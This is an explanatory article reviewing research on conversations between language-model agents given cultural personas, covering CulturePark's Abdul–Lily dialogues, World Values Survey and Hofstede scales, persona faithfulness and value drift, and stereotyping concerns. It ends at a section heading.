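# Conversations between language-model agents playing people of different cultures: understanding, disagreement and the conclusions they reach

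## What these conversations are and what is asked of them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of a person the user describes. Researchers use them to simulate conversations between people of different cultures. They give each of two or more models an identity, such as an Egyptian farmer or a Norwegian student, set a topic, and let the models take turns. Some researchers want text for training other models, some want answers with less cultural bias, and some want a stand-in for a human group that would be expensive to recruit.

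*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) stages such a conversation between Abdul, who represents Arabic culture, and Lily, who represents English-speaking culture. They discuss a question from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of beliefs and values, about whether making their parents proud has been one of their main goals in life. Abdul strongly agrees. He says that parents have the highest authority in his culture, and that meeting their expectations is both a duty and an honour. Lily says she understands and respects this, but that "as an American girl" she may see it differently, because Western culture emphasises self-discovery and following one's own dreams. Abdul says he understands and respects her view too, but keeps his own, now appealing to filial piety. Lily appreciates his values but repeats that personal fulfilment should come first, so neither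 changes position. In another exchange on the same question, Lily moves closer to Abdul's view and settles on a balance between family expectations and personal happiness.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, wrote both parts, so Abdul and Lily differ only in the text the model received. A *prompt* is the text that a user or program sends to a language model, and the model replies to it. In this field, an *agent* is a language model that runs with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation, and takes turns with others. Its *cultural persona* is the part of its instructions that specifies which country, culture, background or values to represent. A controlling program sends Abdul's persona and the survey statement to the model and copies the reply into Lily's record. It then sends that record to the model with Lily's persona, and continues for as many turns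 as the researchers want.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model itself, whereas a prompt affects only the current conversation. An *LLM judge* is a language model that researchers use to label or score what other models write. Li and colleagues gave passages of dialogue to a GPT-4 model and asked it to answer yes or no to whether each passage reflected cross-cultural understanding. Judges make it practical to score thousands of dialogues, but the scores are only as good as the judge. When researchers write that an agent "understands" something or "changes its mind", they have observed a pattern in its text, which does not settle whether anything more lies behind the text.

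### What counts as a culture

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) adopts a definition of culture as a way of life that a group shares and that sets it apart from other groups. Culture has a material side (food, clothing, names, places of worship) and a non-material one (beliefs, values, customs, habits of speech). A whole way of life can't fit into a prompt, so researchers use a proxy, a simpler label that stands in for the culture. Of the 90 papers that *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) reviewed, 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers, over half of them from 2025, and labelled each with the proxy it uses, such as a language or a country.

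Researchers often make this choice for practical reasons. Li and colleagues, who sort their agents by language, grant that language is only a part of culture, but point out that a researcher can find tests for Arabic and not separate ones for Morocco and Jordan. Sorting by language can hide large differences between countries in real survey answers. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares WVS and related data from 24 countries. In Spain, 57% of people agreed with the statement that Abdul and Lily discussed, compared with 93% in Mexico, so a single "Spanish" persona cannot accurately represent both countries.

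Other researchers divide people more finely. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment* sorts cultures by region and uses only English. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) uses personas for groups within a country, such as "Chinese, Buddhist", and compares the model's answers with those of the matching survey respondents. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) base each persona on one real respondent, copying that person's age, religion, work, schooling, other circumstances and position on a scale of values. They group the personas into eight cultural regions, including Confucian, African-Islamic and Protestant Europe, but two personas from the same country may hold quite different values.

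*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a synthesis of over 50 papers, calls such proxies "partial windows". They are useful as long as nobody mistakes a test of one part of a culture, such as answers to a questionnaire, for a test of the whole. Chakraborty and colleagues add that dataset builders rely more on coarse labels than on the frameworks social scientists have developed for the purpose, probably because labels are easier to apply at scale.

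### The surveys behind the personas

The WVS has run since 1981. According to World Values Survey (2025), it has collected data from over 120 countries, and its eighth wave, which runs from 2024 to 2026, covers subjects from family and religion to migration and trust in government. Most of the comparisons here rest on the seventh wave. Combined with the European Values Study, a parallel project that shares many of its questions, that wave includes answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions. Researchers use the survey both to write personas and to check what the personas say. This requires some care, because an agent that repeats a survey answer from its prompt has shown only that it can follow instructions.

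Lily's answer is a good case for such a check. In figures from King's College London, 81% of Americans agreed that making their parents proud had been a main goal in life, so Lily is not a typical American on this point. The share was 79% in the United Kingdom and 77% in Australia, and ranged from 53% in Norway to 99% in Egypt and Indonesia. Abdul fits the Egyptian data well. Common impressions of East Asia would not have helped a persona writer much, since the shares in China (76%) and Japan (58%) were both below that of the United States. These percentages combine people who agreed with people who agreed strongly, so they may hide differences between countries in how firmly people hold the view. In the raw counts for Egypt in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, 1,008 of 1,200 respondents agreed strongly, 185 agreed,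 and one disagreed.

Researchers often reduce the hundreds of survey questions to a few scales, because a persona built from all of them is unwieldy. The best-known reduction, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, is a map that places each society on two axes by its answers to ten of the questions. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, close ties between parents and children, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values, which give these things less weight. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, which favour individual freedom, tolerance and a say in public decisions. There are countries in all four corners of the map: Morocco is traditional and survival-oriented, Russia secular and survival-oriented, most of Latin America traditional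 and self-expressive, and the Nordic countries secular and self-expressive. The United States is unusually traditional for such a rich country, which helps explain the 81%.

World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) claims that, many nuances aside, human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. Some statisticians think the data support one dimension about as well as two, and some scholars of intercultural communication object that the map treats countries as fixed types and ranks them. The map still appeals to persona writers because it lets them describe a person's values with only two settings. Atif and colleagues set each to high, medium or low based on that person's own answers to the ten questions.

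The other scale that recurs in this literature comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared the answers of some 117,000 employees of IBM in the late 1960s and early 1970s. His scheme now has six dimensions:

- power distance, or how far people accept that power is unequal;
- individualism as against collectivism;
- masculinity as against femininity, since renamed motivation towards achievement and success;
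- uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with ambiguity;
- long-term as against short-term orientation;
- indulgence as against restraint.

A questionnaire of 24 items, the VSM 2013, produces the scores. Power distance, for example, is

PDI = 35(μ₇ − μ₂) + 25(μ₂₀ − μ₂₃) + C

where μ₇ is the average answer to question 7 across everyone in the sample, the other μ terms are the averages for their questions, and C is a constant that moves the result onto a convenient range. Researchers can have a model answer the same questions and measure how far its six scores lie from a country's.

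The formula takes averages as input and describes a national group. Hofstede warned against reading the scores as descriptions of individuals. Japan scores high on uncertainty avoidance, for example, but many Japanese people are at ease with change. The same caution applies to the WVS. If 81% of Americans agreed with the statement about parents, about one in five did not, and Lily could be one of them. The United States also has the highest individualism score on Hofstede's scale, 91, and a persona written from that number might well talk as she does. An American could therefore hold Lily's views, but she is a doubtful choice to represent Americans in general.

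### What each purpose requires

How much that matters depends on what the conversation is for. Most of the text that language models learn from is in English and carries Western opinions, so a developer who wants a model for Arabic or Bengali users has less to train it on. Staged dialogue can supply some of the missing text, because it turns a survey answer such as "strongly agree" into reasons, examples and replies to objections. Li and colleagues extracted opinions from such dialogues and fine-tuned a separate model for each of eight cultures. For this purpose it hardly matters whether Abdul listens to Lily, but he has to say things that Arabic speakers would recognise as theirs, and those things have to vary, since a model learns little from a thousand versions of one sentence.

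When the aim is a less biased answer, it matters a great deal that the agents listen to one another. In nearly all the studies that *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* reviewed, models showed a bias towards Western culture or the English language, or performed better on them. A group of agents with different personas might do better, because one may raise a point that the others leave out. Chakraborty and colleagues found two recurring motives for building systems from several agents, which were to divide complex work among specialised parts and to make interactions and output culturally diverse. Some procedure then has to turn the agents' contributions into a single reply. During that procedure, an agent should give up its answer when it meets a better reason, rather than defend its persona against every argument. It should keep its answer if the others merely outnumber it.

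In a simulation, the group as a whole has to resemble the population it represents. Atif and colleagues have personas from different regions discuss matters such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age, over several conversations, to find out whether agents can replace human participants in social research. This requires the right spread of views. In a simulated United States, roughly four agents in five should want to make their parents proud, and one should not. A hundred copies of one believable persona would not reproduce that spread. The agents should also change their views about as often as people do, and for similar reasons. That is harder to check because it requires a record of real people having a comparable discussion.

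How often agents persuade each other is a good or bad result depending on what the conversations are for. For example, an agent playing Lily might persuade an agent playing Abdul, who comes from a different culture. If the conversation is meant as training data, Abdul's new opinion is an error, because it is labelled with the wrong culture. If the agents are looking for a better answer, it may be progress. If they are simulating real people, it is right or wrong depending on how often people in Abdul's position change their minds.

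### Knowing, understanding, respecting, agreeing

Reports of "cross-cultural understanding" between agents tend to run together four different things.

Knowing a custom means being able to state it or apply it. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of kosher food. A tester can ask a model which foods the rules forbid, or ask it for a kosher recipe and count it as a factual error if the recipe includes pork. Either way there is a correct answer, which a model can learn the same way it learns the capital of Peru.

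Understanding the reasons also requires being able to explain why the custom matters to the people who keep it, in terms they would accept, and to work out what follows in a case nobody has mentioned. Suppose Abdul is offered a distinguished job abroad while his father is ill. The 99% figure for Egypt would not reveal his difficulty, but anyone who has followed his talk of duty and honour can see that the job would make his parents proud and that leaving might fail them.

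A speaker respects another person's reasons by treating them as reasons a sensible person could act on, and by not mocking them or explaining them away. This is possible with little understanding. A visitor who takes off her shoes at the door because her hosts do respects the custom of the house, even if she has no idea why they follow it. A swindler who exploits a son's sense of duty may understand it perfectly without respecting it.

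Agreeing means taking the position oneself, and people can do that without any of the rest. Most Americans in the survey agreed with Abdul's answer, and many of them had no doubt never thought about filial piety.

In her first reply, after a single turn from Abdul, Lily says she respects and understands his view, then disagrees with it. The text shows that she disagrees but not that she understands, since a model can write "I understand and respect your perspective" in reply to almost anything. To test whether she understands him, a researcher would have to ask her to give Abdul's reasons in new words, or put the case of the job abroad to her.

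Much of the existing research was not designed for that. Chakraborty and colleagues sort the field into nine cultural capabilities, from translation to the avoidance of harm. They separate knowledge of a culture from alignment with its values, but they classify understanding as a kind of knowledge, and none of the nine capabilities is respect for a view the speaker does not share. Bagheri Nezhad reports a related criticism that "trivia-centered" testing reduces culture to static facts and survey answers. Conversation could provide a harder test, because the other speaker can object or raise a case that was not in the prompt.

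The first question is whether an agent expresses the identity in its persona when it begins to talk, and whether that identity lasts once another agent pushes back. The second is whether the agent understands the other speaker's reasons or only produces the phrases of someone who does. The third is whether disagreement leads two agents to a conclusion that takes account of each other's reasons and holds up when checked, or only makes them sound more alike.

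## Giving an agent a cultural identity, and whether it holds

Without a persona, a language model tends to answer questions about values as a Western European might. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical human, and its answers landed in the Catholic European part of the Inglehart–Welzel map. When they asked it to answer as the average person of a particular country, its answers moved towards that country's position but stopped short of it. In a conversation, a persona has to bring the agent to the right starting position and also keep it there while another agent argues, unless the argument gives the character a good reason to move.

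### Four kinds of persona

The shortest persona names only a country, so whatever the agent says about family or religion comes from associations the model formed in training. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), the prompt begins "You are a native from", followed by one of ten backgrounds, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then judges whether an answer suits local values. One of the ten is "Arabia countries", which puts everyone from Morocco to Iraq under one label.

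Those associations can be much too strong. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four open models answer questionnaires as 300 simulated people per country. For each question, they measured how far each simulated country's distribution of answers lay from the average of all the countries, then divided the mean distance by the same figure for real respondents. At 100%, simulated countries differ as much as real ones. The researchers call a higher score caricature and a lower one flattening. When the prompt said only that a person was born in a country and lived there, the scores ran from 184% to 501%. The measure rises steeply, since exaggerating the real differences by half produces scores of 231% to 254%, but the models exceeded that in seven of the eight tests. The measure also ignores direction, so a simulated Kenya could differ from the average in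 the wrong way and still score well.

A short biography adds an age, a job, a family and a place. Researchers can write these by hand or take them from a collection such as NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas*, which holds invented people whose characteristics match national statistics, including 6 million for Japan and 21 million for India. The extra detail makes each agent sound more like an individual, but it can also weaken the differences between countries. In the experiments by Chae and colleagues, the richest biographies, with attributes for personality, beliefs and lifestyle, scored between 14% and 59%, so the simulated countries had become nearly alike. This was partly because the researchers drew the attributes from one fixed list regardless of country, which gave their Kenyans and Germans the same mix of traits. The same biographies did best on most of the usual tests of how well each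 country's simulated answers match the real ones. Those tests hardly penalise the loss of differences between countries, because answers near the overall average are fairly close to every country's.

A third kind of persona describes a real survey respondent. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, condensed individual WVS records into descriptions of about 60 words. One describes a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia, whose worldview is "strongly traditional and authority-respecting" and who generally trusts other people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) words its personas in three ways, as an interview transcript, a description addressed to "you" and a description in the first person. Some researchers build personas from survey averages instead of individual respondents. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models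 via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives every country four personas, one each for its young, middle-aged and older respondents and one for the whole population. Averages suit a project that needs a typical view from each country, but they leave out people who disagree with most of their compatriots, as Lily does.

The fourth kind lists what the person believes instead of telling a life story. Abels and colleagues took respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, turned each answer into a sentence, and gave a model the list. They then asked it other WVS questions and averaged its answers over many such personas. They tested ten countries and several families of models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. For most combinations of model and country, lists of values predicted the national average better than a country name or a demographic biography, and the gains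 were largest for countries with little training data, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality to a list of values helped only a little, whereas predictions from demographic biographies depended on it heavily. The method requires somebody to have already surveyed the country's people about their values.

Values may also be easier to convey than feelings. In *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a family background, a profession, a personality and scores on Hofstede's six dimensions, and had them react in the local official language to needless paperwork. They compared the agents' three strongest emotions with those that software had detected in the faces of human participants. Participants in Germany showed anger, frustration and confusion, and GPT-5 named almost the same three without any persona.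 Participants in mainland China showed fear, surprise and anger. No model put fear among its top three, and the cultural persona left GPT-5's poor match unchanged and made Gemini 3 Pro's worse. The study covers a single scenario, and reading emotions from faces is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with a model whose responses are Western by default and change little when it is given a cultural persona.

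The task that accompanies the persona matters too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to answer 101 questions from the WVS as a person from a given country, and also to predict what such a person would say. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance, GPT-5.4 began about 0.34 from the human answers. Role-play reduced that distance by 0.031 and prediction by 0.073. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B also did better when predicting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally badly at both. Some distance would always remain, since one answer can't match a whole population's. But role-play evidently failed to bring out some of what at least three of the models had learned about other countries, and a conversation between personas consists entirely of role-play.

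### 1,200 survey respondents in conversation

All of these tests consist of single questions. In September 2026, Atif and colleagues tested what happens when the personas talk. They measured *faithfulness*, which is whether an agent expresses its assigned values when it begins to talk, and *value drift*, which is a change in the values it expresses over repeated conversations.

The researchers began with the roughly 90,000 people in the seventh wave of the WVS, removed those with missing details and those from areas with few respondents, and drew about 1,200 at random from eight cultural regions. GPT-4o gave each person a name and wrote a biography of about 100 words. The agent's instructions also stated the person's position on the two axes of the map and a communication style, meaning how hard the agent tries to persuade and how open it is to other views. The researchers assigned the style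 at random so that no culture was tied to a particular one.

Each agent belonged to one of five occupational groups, and each group had three topics. For example, farm workers and owners discussed limits on water use, students discussed the cost of higher education, and people who were retired, unemployed or keeping house discussed the retirement age. Each topic consisted of a claim and five aspects to discuss, such as how water limits affect small farms compared with large ones. The researchers paired agents from different cultural backgrounds and presented each exchange as a private discussion between two members of a social-media group. The 3,895 conversations averaged nearly ten turns, and the average agent took part in about six of them.

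Before every reply, the agent had to work through a series of steps:

- infer the other speaker's position on both value axes, with "unknown" as an option;
- rate how compelling the other speaker's case was;
- decide whether to adapt its own stance for the moment, maintain it or reject the challenge;
- decide whether to take anything from the other speaker's values into its own.

The agent then wrote its reply, in 30 words or fewer. After each conversation, a model summarised what each agent had argued and whether its stance had shifted. The summary went into that agent's instructions for later conversations, so an agent that had conceded something to one stranger had a record of it when it met the next.

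The researchers ran the simulation with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each agent's conversations and rated the agent on two five-point scales, one from strongly traditional to strongly secular and the other from strongly survival-focused to strongly self-expressive, with "balanced" in the middle of each. Under the strict rule, a persona with traditional values counted as faithful only if the judge rated it as leaning or strongly traditional in its first two conversations. Under the lenient rule, a "balanced" rating also counted.

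| Model | Faithful, strict | Faithful, lenient | Drifted, strict | Drifted, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Under the strict rule, more than half of the personas failed at the outset with every model. The lenient rule lowers the failure rate by only three to eight percentage points. It would pass a traditional persona that merely sounded neutral, so in most failures the agent must have either leaned the wrong way or taken a side when its persona was moderate.

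The second kind was common. At the start, 19.8% of the personas were moderate on both axes. By the end, the judge placed only 13.0% of GPT-4o's agents there, 7.7% of Gemini's and 6.6% of Gemma's. The largest movement was among personas that were traditional on one axis and moderate on the other, many of which ended up traditional and survival-focused. That combination made up 10.3% of the assigned profiles, but in the final ratings it accounted for 18.4% of GPT-4o's agents, 37.2% of Gemini's and 39.2% of Gemma's. Some rare combinations, such as secular and survival-focused, also grew, so the agents did not simply converge on one point.

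This direction is surprising for models that usually lean Western and liberal. Atif and colleagues suggest that the models favour talk of security when a topic involves values. The topics may also have contributed. Water limits, unemployment benefits and the retirement age all concern people's livelihoods, so a speaker with almost any values will bring up economic security, and a judge may record that as a survival orientation. Topics such as marriage or religious education might have shifted the same personas in a different direction.

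### Which personas failed

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 1,200 agents to see which demographic details, assigned values and communication styles predicted failure. A persuasive style was the strongest predictor for all three language models, multiplying the odds of failure by about five for GPT-4o and by more than three for the other two. Because the researchers had assigned the styles at random, this link is more likely to be causal than the others they found, such as the higher failure rate of lower-class personas with Gemini and of men with Gemma. They guess that an instruction to persuade triggers general habits of argument learned in training, which override the persona. It's also possible that forceful arguments made the agents' values harder for the judge to recognise. In either case, researchers studying persuasion between cultures have to use the communication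 style in which the personas were least reliable.

Personas at either end of an axis were more likely to be faithful than those in the middle. A description such as "strongly traditional" suggests a recognisable character to play, whereas a person with moderate values has few distinctive things to say. But a great many people in the survey have moderate values.

The researchers then removed the biographies and gave agents only their values. Strict faithfulness rose from 44.2% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 44.6% to 68.3% for Gemini, but only from 32.1% to 39% for Gemma. This agrees with what Abels and colleagues found about lists of values, and it suggests that demographic details affect how agents behave. If a prompt describes an elderly farmer with little schooling who prefers secular values, the model's assumptions about elderly farmers may override the stated values.

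The two tests aren't quite comparable, however. The second used only 82 personas, which the researchers chose to cover the combinations of values rather than to mirror the full sample, and some profiles are easier to express than others. In a sample that small, chance can shift a percentage by about ten points in either direction. The improvements for GPT-4o and Gemini are too large to be due to chance, but Gemma's may well be. A better test would run the same 82 personas with and without their biographies.

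### Why low drift means little here

Fewer than 7% of the personas drifted with any model. This doesn't show that cultural identities hold up well under argument, because the measure compares what an agent said at first with what it said over its whole history, without comparing either to the values in its persona. If an agent with a self-expression persona argues for job security in its first conversation and again in its sixth, its drift is zero, even though it never represented the person it was based on. This also explains how the final map could look so different from the assigned one when so few agents drifted. Most of the difference had appeared by the end of the first two conversations.

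Some of the stability comes from the design of the study. The instructions for every turn included a reminder that "values are deeply ingrained" and need time and repeated engagement to change, so an agent whose values stayed the same was following its instructions. The judge also rated the first two conversations and the whole history in a single reply. Those two conversations made up about a third of the average agent's history, and a judge that has just rated an agent "leaning traditional" is likely to repeat that rating. Atif and colleagues point out that human values are also stable over the years, but they do not claim that their simulation reproduces the way human values change. Its low drift rates don't show whether an agent that did express its values would keep them under pressure.

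The faithfulness figures also depend on the judge. Two people from different cultural backgrounds rated 40 of the conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the people and Gemini 3 Flash, the model chosen as judge, was 0.41, compared with 0.10 for GPT-5.2, the other candidate. Gemini agreed much more closely with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). Atif and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the percentages as approximate and to rely on the overall pattern, in which many personas fail early and few change later.

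That reading of the first half of the pattern seems right. Random mistakes by the judge would usually make a faithful agent look unfaithful, so the true rate could be well above 44%. But the judge would have to make a great many mistakes to make a large majority of faithful agents look like a minority. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemma is more reliable still, because the same judge scored both. The evidence for the second half is weaker, for the reasons above.

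### Do the conversations resemble human ones?

Atif and colleagues also compared the dialogues with OUMdials, a collection of human conversations on similar social questions. To measure style, they had a model label what each utterance does, such as agreeing, asking for clarification or stating an opinion, and compared how often different speakers did each. To measure content, they converted the utterances into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared those. Both scores have a maximum of 1, which identical speakers would get.

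GPT-4o's agents were more alike in style than the human speakers, with an average similarity of 0.86. Gemini's agents were about as varied in style as the human speakers, and Gemma's, at 0.63, were more varied. The human speakers tended to make more similar points than the agents did, with an average content similarity of 0.73, compared with less than 0.6 for the agents of all three models.

The content result partly reflects the set-up. An agent playing a farmer talked about irrigation and one playing a student talked about tuition fees, so their conversations would differ whatever their values were. When the researchers compared only conversations on the same topic, GPT-4o's were about as similar in content as the human ones, with both scoring above 0.75. Variety is also a poor sign of cultural diversity, since Gemma's dialogues were the most varied in style and content but its personas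 were the least faithful.

### Drift across turns and languages

Other studies report less stable personas. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B, talking to a copy of itself, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban describe two other faults that build up when models talk to each other. Agents confuse their roles, or they gradually start to mirror their partner, which Luo and Laban call echoing. In 2024, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney reported an extreme case in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, in which agents took on another agent's nationality.

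*Simulating Multipersona Cultural Interaction* (NeurIPS 2025) staged conversations between NVIDIA's synthetic people. The agents conveyed their backgrounds well, but they also invented facts, drifted during the exchange and behaved inconsistently across languages. Their success in conveying background can be reconciled with the low faithfulness in the later study, because an agent can show its background just by mentioning the job or home town given in its prompt. Showing that it holds traditional values is harder, since it has to work out what those values imply for remote work or automated shops and argue accordingly.

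It is hard for an agent to avoid inventing details, because a 100-word biography leaves out most of a life and the other speaker may ask about any of it. *PICon* (2026) interrogates agents over many turns and checks whether their answers are consistent with each other, match real-world evidence, and stay the same when the questions are repeated. None of the eight widely used persona agents it tested did well on all three checks.

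Atif and colleagues ran every conversation in English and name this as a limitation. It may be an important one, because a model playing a native speaker behaves differently from a model working in that speaker's language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares the two for advice about personal relationships, across 12 languages. With a native-speaker persona, the models' advice was more confrontational and offered less support for changing one's behaviour than when they worked in the language itself. In a check that included Claude Opus 4.6, these differences kept the same direction across three wordings of the persona but varied in size. An agent playing a Japanese person in English may therefore differ from one working in Japanese from the start of the conversation.

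One remedy for drift is to repeat the persona. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included the speaker's profile and cultural context at every stage of writing a dialogue, and later also had speakers use their native languages. With speakers from eight countries, repeating the profile and context made stances steadier and arguments more varied. But repetition can be a drawback when the aim is a better answer, because an agent that rereads its profile before every turn may keep its position even after hearing a good reason to give it up.

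### The charge of stereotyping

Many critics object to giving agents cultural personas at all, arguing that a persona turns a culture into a stereotype. The exaggerated national differences that Chae and colleagues measured support this objection. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) reports further evidence from Kamruzzaman and colleagues, who found that models with a nationality persona attribute certain emotions disproportionately to certain nations. When Abdul speaks of duty and Lily of following her dreams, a reader may learn more about how English-language text usually portrays Arabs and Americans than about the people themselves.

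Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, press a further point, that a fixed label is wrong even for one person. Someone who grew up in two countries draws on both, and most people speak differently to a boss than to a cousin. Their system treats the culture of the person it is talking to as a mixture that it revises every turn. It keeps a handful of national profiles, each made of Hofstede's six scores, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest utterance. It then blends their weighted average, c̄, with a profile ĉ that it reads directly from the speaker's style:

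c = (1 − λ)c̄ + λĉ

where λ sets how much the direct reading counts. On SOTOPIA, a test of social skill in role-played scenes, this raised the overall score of the small model Qwen2.5 7B from 3.56 to 3.80. The test shows that the system helps a model handle social situations, not that it portrays cultures more accurately. The stereotypes have not gone away either. In the researchers' own example, a speaker who stresses personal autonomy shifts the mixture towards the United States, so an Egyptian who values independence would count as partly American, which is the kind of inference Hofstede warned against.

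The best reply to the charge is to sample personas from a survey, as Atif and colleagues did. If every agent copies a real respondent, the researcher doesn't have to decide what an American is like, and a random sample will include its share of people like Lily. The benefit depends on copying real people. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) builds personas from WVS variables but uses language models to decide which country goes with which values. Its personas come disproportionately from North America and Europe, and the paper warns that they may reinforce "simplified cultural caricatures". Samples of real respondents can also be skewed. Atif and colleagues removed everyone with missing details, over 40% of the original respondents, and those people may well differ from the rest.

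Sampling guarantees variety in the prompts, but the model may still give similar answers to different prompts. Ziaei tested this on respondents from 12 countries. For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means that the model preserved the full spread of opinion. The ratio was 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.60 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini, so the more recent models were hardly better. Some shrinkage is expected when a model gives the most likely answer for each persona, because two people with the same 60-word description will often disagree. But the personas added little accuracy. GPT-4o predicted 52.8% of individual answers correctly, while ignoring the personas and always giving the most common answer to each question would have got 52.6% right.

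The loss seems to come mostly from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Llama 3.1 70B spread its answers more widely than real people do, with a ratio of model spread to human spread of 1.22. After the first stage, which trains the model on example responses to instructions, the ratio was 0.59, and accuracy had improved by less than a point. Ziaei then fine-tuned a descendant of the same model on WVS answers. This produced the most accurate model in the study, at 57.9%, but the ratio fell to 0.50 overall and to 0.11 for Nigeria, where the simulated respondents gave almost identical answers. For Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, the ratio stayed between 0.70 and 0.87. The reply from survey sampling is therefore weakest for the countries whose people are most exposed to stereotyping.

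More randomness in the choice of answers did not help. Ziaei raised the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its likeliest output, and the ratio for the fine-tuned model went from 0.50 to 0.51. Abels and colleagues had more success by adjusting the probabilities directly. If *p* is the probability that a model gives to answer *k* on a survey scale, and *r* is the number of that answer, they replace *p* with a new probability

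q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β r_k)

A larger T spreads the probability over more answers, and β keeps the average from shifting as a result. T is estimated from human answers to other questions. The correction brought the distributions much closer to the human ones without making the averages less accurate. However, it needs a numbered list of possible answers, which an agent doesn't have when it is composing its next remark in a conversation.

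## The CulturePark dialogues and the claim of mutual understanding

CulturePark, the 2024 system that produced Abdul and Lily, avoids the problem of unfaithful personas by writing each character's opinion into the prompt. Li and colleagues concluded from the resulting dialogues that agents try to understand each other's opinions and the cultural reasons behind them. On their conference poster, they wrote, "Communication triggers LLMs' cross-cultural understanding ability". If communication does have this effect, agents should understand more after talking than before, and more than agents that never talked.

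### How the dialogues are made

In CulturePark, an agent called Lily is the "main contact", who talks to all the others. Li and colleagues made her an English speaker because they think language models role-play best in English. Her partners, the "cultural delegates", represent eight cultures: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Each culture has a male and a female delegate, such as Abdul and Fatima or Joon and Haeun. Delegates talk to one another only in some trial conversations within a single culture, so every cross-cultural conversation pairs a delegate with an English speaker.

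Every dialogue starts from a seed, a survey question paired with one culture's answer. The researchers took 4,100 seeds from the WVS and from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One Pew question is whether men make better business executives than women. The number of seeds per culture ranges from 250 for Chinese to 650 for Bengali.

The model then receives a background text. The version Li and colleagues print for the question about parents describes Abdul as "an Arabian boy" and Lily as "an American girl". It also includes Abdul's strong agreement with the survey statement and the instruction "All of Abdul's statements should conform to the thinking." The researchers introduced this method, which they call self-calibration, because the model otherwise departed from the survey. In their example, the seed answer for Arab respondents is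 strong agreement that children suffer when a mother works for pay. Without the instruction, Abdul argued that a working mother benefits her children.

The agents also tended to repeat themselves after a few turns. To counter this, the program inserts "self-guidance" prompts between turns. One is a question about whether anything in the speaker's culture is relevant to the problem. Another reads, "Do you agree with her? Provide more reasons to support your idea." The alternative is free chat, in which the agents continue without these prompts.

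The choice between guided dialogue and free chat may affect how a conversation ends. Li and colleagues print one dialogue of each kind about making parents proud, with the same characters and the same background text. At the end of the guided one, Lily still puts personal fulfilment first. In the free chat, the two thank each other at length, and by the sixth turn Lily "completely" agrees that making one's parents proud is a beautiful way to strengthen the family bond. Two dialogues can't establish a pattern, but asking speakers for more reasons to support their own idea encourages them to keep it.

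The dialogues themselves are not the training data. A program refines them in three steps:

1. GPT-4 goes through the delegate's turns and extracts opinions, such as that Arabs equate their parents' happiness with their own success.
2. A model compares each opinion with the seed answer. If the opinion follows from the seed answer, the program keeps it. If it contradicts the seed answer, the model rewrites it and checks it again. The program drops irrelevant opinions.
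3. The program sorts the remaining opinions by meaning into at most ten clusters, and keeps one opinion from each cluster at random.

This leaves 41,000 samples, ten for each seed. Each sample contains a question, an answer and a reason, such as strongly agreeing because people show love and respect for their elders by pleasing them. The second step, which Li and colleagues call factual verification, checks whether an opinion is consistent with the survey answer that the delegate had to defend from the start, not whether it is true.

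The refinement also discards everything Lily says. If Abdul adopted her view, the program would rewrite or discard his new opinion. This is sensible for making Arabic training data, but it leaves the models trained on CulturePark with no examples of one speaker responding to another.

### What the two theories predict

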